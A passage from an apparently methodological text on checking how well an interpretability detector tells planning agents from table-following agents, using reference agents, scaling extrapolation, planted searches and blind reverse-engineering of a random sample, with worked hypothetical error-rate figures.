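An evaluator could include borderline reference agents, such as MuZero agents that run two to ten simulations per move, hybrids that rarely search, and networks trained to follow a table while also predicting their own later moves. Reporting the detector's error rates for each kind would let others recalculate the average for a different mixture of agents.

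The evaluator could train reference planners and table-followers with one million, ten million and 100 million parameters, then predict the detector's error rates on the largest agents from its error rates on the smaller ones. If the prediction fails, there is little reason to trust the same method for an opaque agent with ten billion parameters, and even a success supports extrapolation only to somewhat larger networks of the same type.

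**Planners inserted into opaque systems.** Chemists sometimes add a known amount of a substance to a sample to check that their instrument can detect it there. An evaluator could do the same by training copies of an opaque agent to solve mazes, planting a search in half of them and a table of the same moves in the rest. The InterpBench method might fix the algorithm in a chosen part of the network. Suppose the detector found 95 per cent of the planners on the panel but finds only 28 of 40 planted searches. The evaluator should then assume a sensitivity of at most about 70 per cent for this agent, since a planner that arose in ordinary training may be harder to find than a planted one. The planted tables would give a false-positive rate under the same conditions.

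**Detailed study of a random sample.** The most direct check would be to reverse-engineer some of the opaque agents. The evaluator could draw 12 at random from the 36 flagged agents in the earlier example, mix them with some that the detector cleared, and give them all to researchers who don't know the verdicts. If six of the 12 turn out to plan, the estimated share of correct positive verdicts is 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 21 to 79 per cent. This estimate doesn't require a base rate or error rates from the panel, but the researchers must reach a firm conclusion about every agent in the sample. If they can explain only the simplest networks, the sample will again consist of the clearest cases.
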